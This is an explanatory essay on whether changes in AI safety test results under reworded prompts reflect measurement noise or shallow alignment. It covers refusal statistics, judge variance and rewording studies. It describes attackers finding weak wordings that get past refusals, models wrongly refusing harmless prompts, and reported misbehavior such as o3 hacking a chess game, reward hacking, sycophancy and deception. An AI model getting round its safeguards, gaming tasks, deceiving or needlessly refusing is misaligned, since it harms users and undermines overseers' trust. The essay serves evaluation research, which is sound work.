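# Whether the sensitivity of AI safety behavior to rewording is measurement noise or evidence about alignment

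## How safety behavior is measured and why rewording moves the numbers

A large language model is a program that generates a reply to a text, called the prompt. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and to avoid some kinds of conduct, such as deceiving users. Developers, academics and government institutes test how well the training worked by sending a model a set of prompts and counting how often it behaves as intended.

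A measured safety rate often changes when someone rewords the prompts, even if the rewording is meant to preserve their meaning. Wording sensitivity is the size of that change. Some researchers regard it as measurement error and want to average it out over many wordings. Others think it shows that a model's safe behavior is shallow or that a reported misbehavior is fragile.

### From a prompt to a percentage

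The simplest safety statistic is the refusal rate, the share of responses in which a model declines a request. An evaluator gathers a set of harmful requests, sends each one to the model one or more times, and passes every reply to a judge, which is a model, rule or person that classifies the reply as refusal, compliance or misbehavior. If the evaluator sends 400 requests five times each and the judge marks 1,900 of the 2,000 replies as refusals, the refusal rate is 95%.

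Published figures are usually variants of this number. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a "harmless response rate" in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1. This is the share of harmful prompts on which the reply did not help with the harm, so safe redirections count as well as flat refusals. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. With no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the model scored 94.67%. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, the same model scored 99.53%, which reduced failures from about one in 19 to about one in 210. Those instructions include safety guidance, so the change is more than a rewording, but the gap shows that a refusal rate depends on the text around the request as well as on the model. Anthropic also publishes an over-refusal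 rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. This second measure is needed because a model that declined everything would have a perfect harmless response rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's replies and actions comply with the company's safety policies. The test conversations come from cases that existing models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a score of 90% does not mean that one in ten replies to the public is unsafe.

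A misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which a model does something its developers or users would not want, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. A run is often a long simulated scenario rather than a single question. In Anthropic's audit of the same Claude model, a second model ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores on some dimensions depend on the choice of scenarios, and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

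A misbehavior rate is meant to measure a propensity, or how likely a model is to do something in given circumstances, rather than whether it can. Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as tendencies to exhibit particular behaviors. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the same distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment*, where capability tests measure what a model can do and alignment tests measure what it will do when it has the opportunity. Researchers cannot infer a model's propensities from its capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety score and its position on a general capability ranking.

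If a model solves a problem under one phrasing, it has the ability to solve it, even if it fails under another. No single phrasing can settle a model's propensity in this way, because the definition of propensity includes the words "in given circumstances", and the wording of the prompt is one of those circumstances.

### Where variation enters

A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the exact text it is given. Two phrasings that a person would call equivalent are therefore different inputs, and the probability of refusal can differ between them. A small shift in the probabilities changes little when the model is nearly certain to refuse, but it can turn a refusal into compliance when the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

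Wording is only one source of variation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) examines the whole testing procedure and finds noise and bias at every stage.

Sampling variation is the difference between a model's responses to the same prompt, caused by randomness in generation. Chat products usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, while many safety researchers turn the randomness off and always take the most probable token. Beyer and colleagues object that a model tested this way can look robust but still often produce harmful replies in ordinary use.

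The judge also adds variation, partly because many replies are hard to classify. In one of Anthropic's test cases, the model declined to name a dose for a drug injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The company's deliberately strict grading flags many such replies as failures. When Beyer and colleagues ran two common judge models over some 5.3 million replies, the judges' results differed by up to 24 points across models and 25 points for particular attacks. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) changed only the judge model's instructions and found that the measured rate of harmful replies moved by up to 24.2 points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined 141 replies from four models and traced 43.8% of the variance in the final estimate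 to the choice of judge model. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but rewording affected some judges differently from others, and this interaction added 12.4%.

Results can also depend on the format of the question, such as whether the model picks a lettered option or writes freely, and on scaffolds, the programs that wrap a model and organize its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds had a small effect on average, but the effect reached 47.5 points for one pairing of model and test. Details that users never see can matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on a small Llama model under several reasonable technical configurations, and the attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time. Without a system message, it succeeded 47% of the time.

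The choice of requests may matter most. Across 60,112 graded outcomes, *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of benchmark (a standard set of test questions) was the largest systematic source of variance in measured safety. Request sets also tend to be small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. Even without any rewording, if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

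### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models, A and B, illustrate the dispute. Each receives the same harmful request in ten wordings, and an evaluator collects enough replies to know the refusal rate on each wording exactly. Model A refuses 95% of the time on every wording. Model B always refuses on nine wordings and refuses half the time on the tenth. Both average 95%, but the standard deviation across wordings is 0 percentage points for A and 15 for B.

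A user who uses one of the ten wordings at random gets a compliant answer 5% of the time from either model. If someone knows each model's worst wording and sends it ten times, the probability of at least one compliant answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for Model A and 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, for Model B.

Which model is safer depends on the target quantity, the number the evaluator wants to estimate. If the target is the average over ordinary users' wordings, the models tie, and Model B's 15 points only make the average harder to estimate. If the target is the worst-case rate, the failure rate on the wording that produces the most failures, Model A's is 5% and Model B's is 50%.

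A small test may not distinguish Model A from Model B. An evaluator who picks a single wording has a 90% chance of seeing no failures from Model B. An evaluator who tries all ten wordings but collects only one reply to each will see no failures from Model A about 60% of the time, and none from Model B 50% of the time.

OpenAI tests its models against attackers who get several attempts and counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help on every one, the same calculation as for the persistent user above. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) shows how averages can hide uneven refusal in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each model, it took 65 or 66 prompts that the model had refused and varied each one 25 times. GPT-4o still refused 95.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the time, but 27.7% of the prompts for GPT-4o and 31.8% for GPT-4.1 got at least some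 compliance on at least one variation.

Those last two figures are lower than an even spread of failures would produce. If every variation had carried the same small risk of failure, roughly 67% and 74% of the prompts would have failed at least once in 25 tries. The failures were concentrated, as they are in Model B, but largely by what the prompt asked for. Requests for ransomware text succeeded on 16% of variations with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never succeeded with either. Heverin found that the type of request predicted failure better than the style of rewording did. Some variations also changed more than the wording, by giving the model a role or asking only for a high-level description. The study is therefore good evidence that a 95% average can hide requests on which a model fails more often, but weaker evidence that wording alone causes those failures.

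### An older problem from capability tests

Researchers first documented prompt sensitivity in tests of what models can do. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points for the model LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap between the best and worst format was far smaller, at 7.5 points. They recommended reporting a range instead of a single score. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. Mizrahi and colleagues argued that different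 users need different summaries of the results, because a developer may care about robustness across wordings, while an engineer building a product can pick the best one.

Newer models are still sensitive to prompt changes that preserve meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and attributed up to half of the variance in a model's scores to such changes. That is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate out sampling variation. Typos and irregular spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores on multiple-choice tests by about 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for paraphrases.

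Safety tests have the same problems because they also run a fixed set of prompts and report a percentage. They are harder to score than multiple-choice tests because they need a judge instead of an answer key. Safety testers also look for the wording that produces the worst results, whereas engineers elsewhere look for the wording that produces the best.

### Two readings and five questions

On the first reading, wording sensitivity is noise. Each wording is a sample from the many that users might have typed, and the goal is to estimate average behavior across them by testing more wordings and combining the results with a suitable formula. On the second reading, wording sensitivity is evidence about alignment. A refusal that changes with the phrasing points to shallow alignment, meaning that safe behavior depends on surface features of the prompt or on the first words of the reply rather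 than on what the user asks for. A misbehavior that changes with the phrasing gives reason to doubt the original report of it.

The two readings part on five questions:

- Is the swing between wordings larger than the swing between repeated replies to the same wording?
- Does the swing come from the tested model, or from the judge and the question format?
- Did the reworded prompt still make the same request, or did it change something to which a model ought to respond?
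- If refusal does shift with wording alone, is the alignment shallow, or was the request close to a line that any policy has to draw somewhere?
- When a misbehavior disappears under a reworded prompt, was it an artifact of the original scenario, or does the model have a propensity that only some prompts bring out?

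## The case for averaging over wordings

On the measurement-error view, the refusal rate on one wording is only an estimate of the average over all the wordings users might type, and the spread between wordings should be included in the error bar.

Running a single wording 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of a model's behavior on that wording but a poor estimate of its behavior across wordings. A national poll that interviews 1,000 residents of one town has the same problem, and interviewing another 1,000 residents of that town doesn't fix it.

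### How much error a single wording hides

The simplest version of the model has three parts:

observed rate = average rate + wording effect + sampling error

The wording effect is the amount by which the refusal rate on a particular wording lies above or below the average. Sampling error comes from the randomness in the model's replies. If an evaluator draws W wordings at random and runs each one K times, the variance of the estimated average (the square of its standard error) is:

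variance of the estimate = (wording variance ÷ W) + (sampling variance ÷ WK)

More runs of the same wordings raise K, which shrinks only the second term. More wordings shrink both.

Suppose that Model B's pattern holds across a large population of wordings: it always refuses on nine in ten and refuses half the time on the weak remainder. Its average is still 95%, with a standard deviation between wordings of 15 points. Sampling variance is zero on the wordings it always refuses and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the weak ones. That averages to 0.025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.8 points. An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 runs could spend it in several ways:

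| Wordings (W) | Runs per wording (K) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |

An evaluator who used only one wording could not detect the 15 points. Nine times out of ten, they would pick a wording that Model B always refuses, observe 1,000 refusals and report a rate of 100%, with a confidence interval a few tenths of a point wide. One time in ten, they would report about 50%, give or take 3 points, and neither interval would contain the true average.

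Even ten random wordings have a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35%, of including no weak one. An evaluator who drew such a sample would again report 100%, with zero variance across wordings. With 100 wordings, the chance of including no weak one is about 1 in 40,000.

Messing found this failure in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Messing replaced the voters with one judge model using one set of instructions, and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals. With 100 comparisons the intervals were reasonably accurate, but with 2,000 they contained the right answer only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the wrong number. Intervals that allowed for variation between judges and between instructions contained the right answer at least 95% of the time.

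Rerunning a test can reduce the variance in its scores only so far. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a coding benchmark. Depending on the model, stable differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in scores, so unlimited reruns could have removed only the other 5% to 41%. Those figures are for different tasks, but the same calculation applies to different wordings of one task. In Model B, differences between wordings account for 47% of the variance of a single run, and rerunning one wording cannot remove that share.

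New wordings cost more than reruns because somebody has to write each one and check that it still makes the same request. If a new wording costs 25 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per wording for Model B is about five, according to the textbook formula for two-stage samples.

### An average over which wordings?

The standard error of 4.8 points in the table applies only if the ten wordings represent a larger set. An evaluator who cares only about those ten can drop the first term of the formula. If one of the ten is weak, the standard error then falls to 0.5 points on the same data.

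*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the score across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose which to use but asks them to state their choice explicitly.

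Generalizing to untested wordings requires a random draw from a defined population. This requirement is the weakest point of the measurement-error view in practice, because almost nobody has a list of the ways real users phrase harmful requests. Researchers usually write paraphrases, or have a language model write them, and count each one equally. If only one real request in 100 uses a weak wording, Model B's average in deployment is 99.5%, not 95%, and adding paraphrases from the wrong population won't correct the error. Paraphrases of a single original also tend to resemble one another, so 100 of them may be only as informative as far fewer independent draws. The requirement also fails for attackers, who don't choose their wordings at random.

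The wordings also have to measure the same thing. Messing requires that the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method stay the same across wordings. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, four versions of the prompt produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth version lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that version. Keeping it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

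### Methods for testing many wordings

Evaluators who accept the argument still need to know how many wordings are enough. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, give a recipe with four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance. They suggest that the mean and variance of the scores should each fall within 0.01 of the true value with a probability of at least 90%.
2. Define the population of prompt variants that preserve the meaning, such as different phrasings of the instructions, answer labels and spacing.
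3. Run a fairly cheap reference model on a large number of variants (they used 100) and treat the results as the truth. Then take subsets of each size and find the smallest size at which all but the most extreme 5% of subsets fall within the tolerance.
4. Draw that many variants at random, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution of scores instead of a single number.

Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on prompt variants of three question-answering benchmarks. The standard deviation of scores across variants ranged from under 1 point to about 7 points. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so a carefully chosen prompt could have supported a different ranking.

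Those were capability tests, and a safety rate can be harder to estimate. Even with enough reruns to eliminate sampling error, an evaluator would need about 600 wordings to have a 90% chance of getting within one percentage point of Model B's average. Step 3 could not reveal this from 100 variants, because a subset containing nearly all of them will have nearly the same average as the full 100, even if that average is far from the population's.

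UK AISI's approach is to estimate all the rates together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software for hierarchical models, which treat results as nested: runs within questions, for example, and questions within subjects. They list prompts among the possible sources of variation. Applied to wordings, the simplest such model has two lines:

refusals on wording w ~ Binomial(K, p_w)

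log-odds of p_w ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line gives each wording its own probability of refusal, p_w. The second converts those probabilities to log-odds and treats them as draws from a bell curve. The software estimates the curve's center, μ, and its width, σ, from all the wordings at once. If a wording has produced three refusals in three runs, the model estimates its refusal rate at less than 100%, closer to the results for the other wordings. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it is most useful when data are scarce. The width σ is a direct estimate of wording sensitivity and has its own uncertainty range.

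The method also corrects for unequal amounts of data. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because there were 6,768 reasoning questions and only 1,257 coding questions. The hierarchical estimate was midway between the scores for the two subjects. The same correction would stop one heavily tested wording from dominating an average refusal rate.

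A bell curve describes Model B poorly, though. Its wordings form two clumps, one at 100% and one at 50%, and the fitted curve would treat the lower clump as the tail of a single group. Luettgau and colleagues recommend fitting rival statistical models and comparing how well each would predict new data. An evaluator could use this method to test the bell curve against a model with two groups, but only if they think of the two-group model in the first place.

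An evaluator can average over wordings and still report the spread. NIST recommends a related class of statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Results on the tables task were more consistent for each question but varied more from question to question than results on the fallacies task. Models A and B differ in much the same way, and reporting both components would distinguish them.

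Some safety researchers already take this approach. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tests whether models deceive users who have given them no reason to, and asks each question in several phrasings. Stronger models gave nearly the same yes-or-no answer every time, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. The study treats this variation as uncertainty and reports 95% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. It states that its evaluation does not require models to answer consistently.

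### What noise does to safety claims

Beyer and colleagues argue that noisy evaluations slow safety research because researchers cannot tell which attacks and defenses work. They point to earlier work on fooling image classifiers, a problem still largely unsolved after a decade, in part because faulty evaluations hid which defenses worked. They also calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would be statistically inconclusive if they rested on public datasets alone.

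Their warning about repeated attempts is also a reason to prefer averages to extremes. Each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. If it does so for 1% of harmless replies, an attack that fails 100 times in a row still has a 63% chance of being recorded as a success. The same error rate would raise an average failure rate by at most one percentage point. Worst cases are also hard to identify reliably. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed between evaluations, especially when budgets were small. The study ranked prompts by performance, not safety, but an evaluator who looks for the worst wording with only a few runs faces the same difficulty.

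Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests can be enough to detect a large effect. In one case, 50 requests were enough to show that a set of attacks succeeded nearly every time. Noise matters most when differences are small, such as when a defense appears to cut failures from 8% to 5%.

The fullest statement of the measurement-error case about misbehavior comes from UK AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and rarely asked how often an impressive sequence of signs would occur by chance. The field collapsed after one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted everything that a chimpanzee called Nim signed, and found that the trainers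 had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies show only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behavior. They write that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", because quirks in the prompt and randomness in the output will produce some bad behavior without any bad intent. A count of bad runs therefore means little until a researcher compares it with a control condition.

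One of their examples is a study of models that cheat at chess by hacking the game. They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But DeepSeek R1's figure was 8%, and the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these might just be bad moves. Another experiment told some models to give wrong answers to hazardous questions and a control group to answer correctly. The first group made more errors, but a tendency to follow instructions would explain that. They also suggest retelling scenarios with a harmless story. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions about dessert is doing the same thing as one that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, and nobody would call the dessert case dangerous.

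This critique is more about controls than paraphrasing, but the wording of a control condition matters too. Suppose a researcher compares deception rates in two scenarios, only one of which gives the model a reason to deceive, and wording alone varies each rate with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the rates then has a standard error of about 21 points, so wording could easily produce a 20-point gap. It is far more informative to write many versions of the scenario and run each one with and without the reason to deceive. If a phrasing raises both rates equally, it doesn't change the difference between them.

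### The same argument about voters

Survey researchers had a version of this dispute decades ago, beginning with interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers, and the correlations between interviews were low. They were about as low over two years as over four, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year correlations lower. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, inferred that some people held real, stable opinions while many others chose almost at random. He took the instability as evidence that there was often no attitude to measure, rather than as measurement error.

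In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen reanalyzed Converse's evidence with a different model. He assumed that each person has a real position but reports it with some error, because the questions and answer categories are vague. Three rounds of interviews can separate error from change, since error weakens the correlations between all rounds equally, while change weakens those between rounds further apart more. Once Achen corrected for the error, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Well-informed people's answers were also almost as erratic as everyone else's, which suggested that the questions were at fault.

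Both readings can fit the same correlations. Suppose the correlation between any two interviews is 0.4. This could mean that 40% of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, or that everyone has a fixed opinion and 60% of the variation in answers is error. To choose between them, we need other evidence, such as the pattern of each person's answers.

Evaluators of language models are better placed to get that evidence than Converse and Achen, who had three answers per person. They can ask a model the same question 1,000 times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and measure the refusal rate on each wording almost exactly. The parallel is also imperfect because the interviewers repeated the same wording each time, so the instability they recorded is closer to sampling variation than to wording sensitivity.

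Zaller and Feldman (1992) later proposed a third account. As Freeder and Turney summarize it, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and sample from them when they answer. Someone might support welfare when thinking about poor children and oppose it when thinking about taxes, and neither answer would be a mistake.

### Does an average need a stable trait?

The main objection to averaging, which follows Converse, is that an error bar seems to presuppose a true value, which in turn seems to presuppose a stable trait behind the answers. Model B has one tendency on most wordings and another on the rest, and it doesn't tend to refuse 95% of the time on any of them. Calling the difference an error assumes a single underlying disposition. Summerfield and colleagues partly support this objection, although they also insist on proper baselines. They argue that a language model has no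 single character, and compare it to an actor whose conduct on stage is little evidence of how the same person behaves elsewhere.

Defenders of averaging reply that an average requires only a population to average over, not a single underlying trait. A stretch of road has an accident rate that an insurer can use, even though no single property of the road explains every crash. If a company receives 10,000 harmful requests a day in wordings drawn from the population in the example, Model B will comply with about 500 of them, whatever is going on inside it. Similarly, Zaller and Feldman's account of voters allows an average over many phrasings to measure the balance of a person's considerations, even if that person has no fixed opinion.

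This answers the objection, but it also makes the average depend on the wordings as much as on the model. If people discover Model B's weak wordings and start using them for half their requests, its refusal rate will fall from 95% to 75% without any change to the model, while Model A's will stay at 95%.

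## The case for treating wording sensitivity as a finding

Researchers who treat wording sensitivity as a finding make three arguments. The first is about what a refusal should depend on (invariance), the second is about who chooses the wording (exposure), and the third is about what a developer claims about the model (universal claims). An evaluator can accept one and reject the others.

### A refusal should follow the request

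If a model refuses because of what a user is asking for, it should be equally likely to refuse under any wording of the same request:

P(refuse | wording 1) = P(refuse | wording 2)

When the two probabilities differ, something besides the request is affecting the decision. Model B fails this test, while Model A passes it despite sometimes complying. Because the test compares probabilities, a difference between two individual replies isn't enough to show whether a model passes.

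*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that some alignment problems are better seen as problems of consistency than as failures to find the best response. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant additions to the prompt made it less sensitive to those additions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes "behavioral safety", the refusal of particular formulations, from "structural safety", a tendency to avoid harm that holds across formulations. A model with only behavioral safety may pass a test and then fail on a phrasing the test left out.

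The best evidence for the argument comes from *Mood Matters* by Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026). They took 100 harmful requests that shared one grammatical form, had a language model write seven grammatical variants of each, and sent them all to 16 models. A request counted as a failure if at least one of ten replies was harmful. In every model, the worst variant failed 15 to 71 percentage points more often than the original form.

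Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on similar subjects, using the models' internal activity on only the original grammatical form. The classifier worked about equally well on all eight forms, so the models' internal representation of harm did not depend much on grammar. However, its accuracy was only about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

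In one small model, Klerings and colleagues found an internal feature that responds to the original grammatical form. When they amplified it, the model refused every reworded harmful request that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features produced refusals about 18% of the time. Suppressing the feature led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases, so the model was responding to harm as well as to grammar. The researchers conclude that safety training does not produce "a clean if-harmful-then-refuse logic". They traced the problem to training data dominated by one grammatical form, and more varied data cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%.

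This argument holds only if the wordings make the same request. If a rewording softens the request or suggests a different purpose, the model may be right to change its answer. Training a model to ignore such differences can also make it ignore useful information. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to disregard hints such as a user's guess at the answer. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

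A model can also be consistent but unsafe, for example if it helps with every harmful request. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that had been trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). So although a large swing in behavior between wordings can be evidence that a model is unsafe, a small swing is little evidence that it is safe.

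The same reasoning can be reassuring when applied to misbehavior. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes differences in behavior under similar prompts as a sign that some bad behavior comes from superficial features of the prompt rather than a stable preference. The sensitivity is still a finding, but it suggests that the model is fragile more than malicious.

### Wrongful refusals of harmless requests

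A model that is sensitive to wording can also refuse requests it should answer. To study this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into clusters of near-equivalent wordings.

They started with 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks on needless refusal. For each one they generated five variants by rewording it, changing its level of formality, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting it with the same intent. Each variant had to pass three automatic checks:

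- Its similarity to the original, as measured by a language model that compares sentences, had to be at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum.
- Its overlap with the original's characters could not exceed 90%, which excluded trivial edits.
- Its combined risk score from three moderation tools had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nine models answered every prompt once, with randomness turned off. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and gave each pair a score:

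confusion score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift measures how much the words in matching positions differ in meaning. Probability shift measures how much the probabilities the model assigned to those words differ, and perplexity contrast measures how much more predictable one prompt was for the model than the other. The refused prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

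| Model | Wrongful refusal rate | Mean confusion index | Confusion rate | Confusion depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
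| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B have almost identical global refusal rates, with about 500 refusals each. But about 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the confusion threshold, compared with two of Qwen 3 8B's. Qwen 3 8B also refused more than twice as often as Qwen 2.5 7B but had a lower confusion rate, so stricter models are not necessarily more erratic.

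The hundredfold gap between Mistral and Qwen exaggerates their difference, since Mistral's mean index is only 0.067 higher than Qwen's. All nine mean indexes lie between 0.670 and 0.754, and the threshold, which Anonto and colleagues picked after trying several values, is near the top of that range.

The confusion rate also differs from a flip rate, which is the share of requests that get more than one verdict across wordings or repeated runs. The accepted neighbors can come from anywhere in the collection, so some may make a different request. The score also rises as the words of the two prompts diverge, which is strange for a measure of contradiction between equivalent prompts. A similarity threshold of 0.60, combined with deliberately hardened keywords, leaves a lot of room for changes in meaning.

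Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's refusals were more coherent when the wording looked risky, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. For close paraphrases that shared few characters with the original, the confusion rate was nearly the same for risky-looking prompts (27.8%) and safe-looking ones (27.3%). Those rates are based on only about 18 and 11 refusals.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, wrote four rewordings of each of 250 harmless prompts and sent the same text to five models. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one rewording. This direct count is better evidence than ParaGuard's that testing a single wording misses wrongful refusals.

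### Users choose their wordings and can try again

An attacker needs only one usable reply and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. According to the exposure argument, rare failures therefore matter more than one would think from the average.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 370 harmful requests. Across the five models, the average share of unsafe replies stayed between 8% and 13% whichever wording they used. But 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Rerunning the original wording five times, with randomness turned off, produced no new failures in the two models they checked. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests failed in the original wording and no single rewording had a higher failure rate, yet 27.8% failed in at least one of the five wordings. The problem could not show up in the averages because different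 requests failed under different wordings.

The user picks the wording, which is a better reason for evaluators to report this combined figure than the one Zhou and colleagues give. They say that safety tests have no answer key "to average toward", which isn't convincing because an average rate of unsafe replies is well defined without one.

Rare failures also add up across many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability, p, that a given query produces a harmful reply, and define three kinds of risk:

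- Worst-query risk is the largest p among the n queries a model receives.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if every p is tiny. With a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, a model produces one harmful reply a day on average. Jones and colleagues found that the largest values of p grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

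Small tests miss much of this risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once with randomness off. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. They also had another model write 25 ordinary rewrites of nearly every request, and the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst rewrite.

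Newer models also fail, though less often. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of the test's scenarios on a single run and in 11% on at least one of ten runs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 23% and 51%. If every scenario had carried the same risk, ten runs would have produced at least one failure in about 26% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for GPT-4o. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, much as Heverin found them concentrated in particular requests.

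How much wording sensitivity adds to the danger depends on what users do. Suppose a user makes ten attempts at the same request, and that one in ten of all possible wordings is weak for Model B. The chance of at least one compliant answer is:

| What the user does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one wording at random and repeats it | 40% | 10% |
| Picks a new wording at random each time | 40% | 40% |
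| Knows the weakest wording and repeats it | 40% | 99.9% |

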